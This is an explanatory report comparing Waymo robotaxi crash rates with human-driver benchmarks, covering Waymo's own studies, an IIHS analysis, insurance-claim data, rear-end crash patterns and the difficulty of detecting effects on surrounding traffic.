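
### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

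Researchers can still test whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human-driven cars. They need only the robotaxis' crashes and miles and a human benchmark, which is the expected number of crashes for human drivers over the same distance in the same area.

Crash records for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because their crashes are reported differently. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included almost any contact. Human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes.

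In a study Waymo published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than in the benchmark, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. The table gives its counts of crashes with any reported injury for selected types. The totals are calculated from the overall reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer crashes.

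| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| **All types** | **about 1,024** | **about 183** | **−82%** |

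The reduction was even larger for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, with about 58 expected and 3 recorded. There are still too few miles to compare deaths alone, because at the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected in 271 million miles.

Waymo bases its benchmark for human drivers on police-reported crashes and passenger-vehicle mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury-crash rate by 47%. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

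### An independent comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. They used the companies' reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a human was driving, and two with no usable description.

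For each of the remaining 736 incidents, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding damage to exposed sensors, which are expensive but break in very minor impacts. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, or 22%. This test is subjective, but it agrees with police involvement, which the reports mention in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

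Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, 4.06. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes lowers its figure to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the IIHS figure. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards the busiest streets.

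Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and would be 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The second comparison is rough because the two teams also selected crashes differently. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison.

### Insurance claims

Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used liability claims instead of police reports. They compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, adjusting the human benchmark by postcode. Jang reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% below the benchmark. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicle technology explains little of the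 difference.

Liability claims against Waymo cover only some of the crashes its cars are in. When a human driver rear-ends a robotaxi, the claim is normally against that driver. The study is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom cause damage that Waymo has to pay for, but weak evidence on whether their driving leads other people to hit them.

### Objections to the comparisons

Streetsblog SF (2026) objected that the IIHS study covers only collisions and leaves out robotaxis that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Quartz (2026) reported another objection, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Both benchmarks partly account for this by comparing the cars with local human drivers and excluding freeways, but the results may not apply to other places or to other companies' vehicles.

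Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A vehicle can beat that average and still drive worse than an alert, sober person.

Empty vehicles also complicate the comparison, because nobody inside can get hurt, and about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants. Airbag data are less affected, since Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% below the benchmark, so empty cars probably explain little of the overall reduction.

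### Why the share of rear-end crashes can grow while their rate falls

Many early crash reports from California described a human driver running into the back of an automated vehicle. This pattern sounds like evidence that such vehicles brake in ways people do not expect. But the share of rear-end crashes also grows if other types of crash simply fall faster, as in this invented example:

| Crashes over the same distance | Human-driven cars | Automated cars |
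|---|---|---|
| Car hits the one ahead | 10 | 1 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 10 | 9 |
| All other crashes | 80 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **20** |
| **Rear-end share** | **20%** | **50%** |

The automated cars have half as many rear-end crashes as the human-driven cars, but these crashes make up a much larger share of their total. The pattern is similar in Waymo's injury data, where front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's crashes and 17% of benchmark crashes, although Waymo has 48% fewer of them than the benchmark. In the IIHS data, the shares are nearly equal, at 30% for Waymo and 31% for human drivers, so the pattern also depends on the benchmark and on which crashes are counted.

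*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless vehicles and human drivers. The comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that do not publish any. A language model sorted the written reports of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Under each of several definitions of a reportable crash, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 19% to 56% of the human share.

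The companies write these reports themselves, and their wording affected the model's results. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore relied on the contact records for rear-end crashes.

In rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers as a group the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car.

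Cars can have a low ratio because they rarely hit others or because others often hit them. The first is true of the automated cars in the invented example, whose ratio is 1 to 9, or 0.11. If they had hit the car ahead twice and been hit 18 times, the ratio would be the same, but other drivers would be running into them 80% more often than into human-driven cars. Only a rate per mile can distinguish these cases.

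### How often people run into the back of a Waymo

In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, based on 13 crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the reduction is just short of statistical significance.

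Waymo's larger data set suggests a smaller reduction, if any, in how often its cars are hit from behind. The data do not show which vehicle hit the other, but Jang's ratio allows a rough estimate. Of Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about 78 would involve another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind. Human-driven cars would be hit from behind in half of the 169 expected crashes, or about 85. For crashes with an airbag deployment, where empty cars matter less, the estimate is about 30, compared with 28 or 29 expected. On these figures, people run into the back of a Waymo about as often as they run into the back of any other car, and nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo's cars seldom hitting the vehicle ahead. The calculation assumes that Jang's ratio, which comes from several companies and earlier years, also applies to Waymo's recent crashes.

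Both estimates are far below what some simulations suggest. In a simulation of Fortaleza, human drivers had about six times as many conflicts behind an automated vehicle as behind another human driver. The increase calculated for mixed pairs in Munich was smaller, at 80%, but even that would be well outside the IIHS confidence interval if crashes rose in proportion to conflicts.

This is the most direct evidence against a large danger to the driver immediately behind a robotaxi. It applies to Waymo's cars, which keep much longer gaps than the automated vehicles in Fortaleza. Conflicts behind them could also be more common than crashes suggest, if a smaller share end in a collision.

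It is unclear whether abrupt braking by automated vehicles causes some of the crashes. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Jang sees no sign in these figures that the automated vehicles' driving style makes others hit them more often. But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so the lower share of stationary cars does not rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

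### Crashes and near misses that leave no record

Suppose a Waymo slows for a pedestrian, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car hits that car from behind. Waymo leaves this crash out of its comparison because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records do not list vehicles that had no contact, so counting such crashes only for Waymo would make the comparison unequal. The rule is reasonable for comparing individual vehicles, but it excludes the crashes that would show an effect on surrounding traffic. The federal order does ask for some crashes without contact, if the automated vehicle contributed or someone alleges that it did, but a company may never learn of the others.

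Near misses are even less likely to be recorded. California's regulator counts any contact, however slight, but not a case where a driver brakes hard and stops a metre short of the car ahead. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) says Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. That was about nine times the company's injury-crash rate across all cities.

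The San Francisco County Transportation Authority has proposed collecting more data. Its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) includes sample reports on minor collisions and on unplanned stops longer than 2 minutes and longer than 15 minutes. Data on stops would help identify where robotaxis disrupt traffic, but would not measure how often other drivers have to brake sharply.

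### What a city's crash total could reveal

If automated vehicles caused extra crashes among other road users, the city's total should rise. The mixing formula gives an idea of how much. Take 1.8 as the rate for mixed pairs and 2.74 for pairs of automated vehicles, both calculated from the Munich simulation. At a share of 1%, the total compared with all-human traffic is

$$0.99^2 + 2(0.01)(0.99)(1.8) + 0.01^2(2.74) \approx 1.016$$

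Conflicts would therefore rise by 1.6%, or by 0.8% at San Francisco's estimated share of 0.5%. The increase at a 1% share would be about 4.5% with the much higher rate from Fortaleza for human drivers behind automated vehicles.

If crashes rose by the same percentage as conflicts, which is uncertain, each of these effects would be smaller than recent yearly changes in the San Francisco urban area. The number of vehicles in police-reported crashes away from freeways there rose by 6.0% from 2022 to 2023 and fell by 4.3% the following year. At the Munich rates, automated vehicles would have to reach a share of nearly 4% to produce a 6% rise.

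Chance variation could hide a rise of 1.6%. The 21,254 vehicles recorded in 2024 correspond to roughly 11,800 crashes, at the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash. If crashes are independent, the difference between two such years has a standard error of about 1.3%, so only a change of more than about 2.5% would be distinguishable from chance.

Traffic also changes from year to year. Daily traffic at 29 fixed sites in San Francisco rose by 5% between 2023 and 2025, according to SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025 Final Report* (2025). If crashes rise with traffic, that increase would raise the total by about three times as much as the effect in question. The same variation would hide a small benefit. Replacing 0.5% of human driving with vehicles that crash 68% less often would lower the number of vehicles in crashes by about 0.3%.

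### Looking at streets instead of cities

A comparison of individual streets would be more likely to find an effect, because robotaxis cluster on certain streets. If the Munich rates applied, conflicts would rise by 16% on a street where robotaxis made up 10% of traffic. Researchers could compare crashes among human drivers on such streets with crashes on similar streets that have few robotaxis, before and after the service began. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS one used this design.

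Such a study would need many streets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% rise in crashes, researchers would need roughly 650 crashes before the change and a similar number after it. If each junction has about one crash a year, as two of the Leeds junctions did, they would have to observe about 650 junctions for a year in each period. Waymo publishes some of the necessary data, including its driverless mileage in small map cells, along with human mileage and crash counts. But the company sends its cars where demand is high, and traffic on those streets may be changing for other reasons, so the comparison would have to account for both.

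Work on robotaxis and traffic has paid more attention to extra driving. Streetsblog SF describes a report on how far robotaxis drive between rides and concludes that the added traffic is "not massive". Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At that proportion, a robotaxi drives about 1.9 miles in total for every mile with a passenger.

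Empty driving reduces the safety benefit per passenger but does not cancel it. Waymo's vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.3 for every million miles with a rider, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human driving. The Waymo rates include only crashes that involve a Waymo, not any conflicts that the extra vehicles cause by lengthening queues. Longer queues contributed to the rise in conflicts in some simulations.
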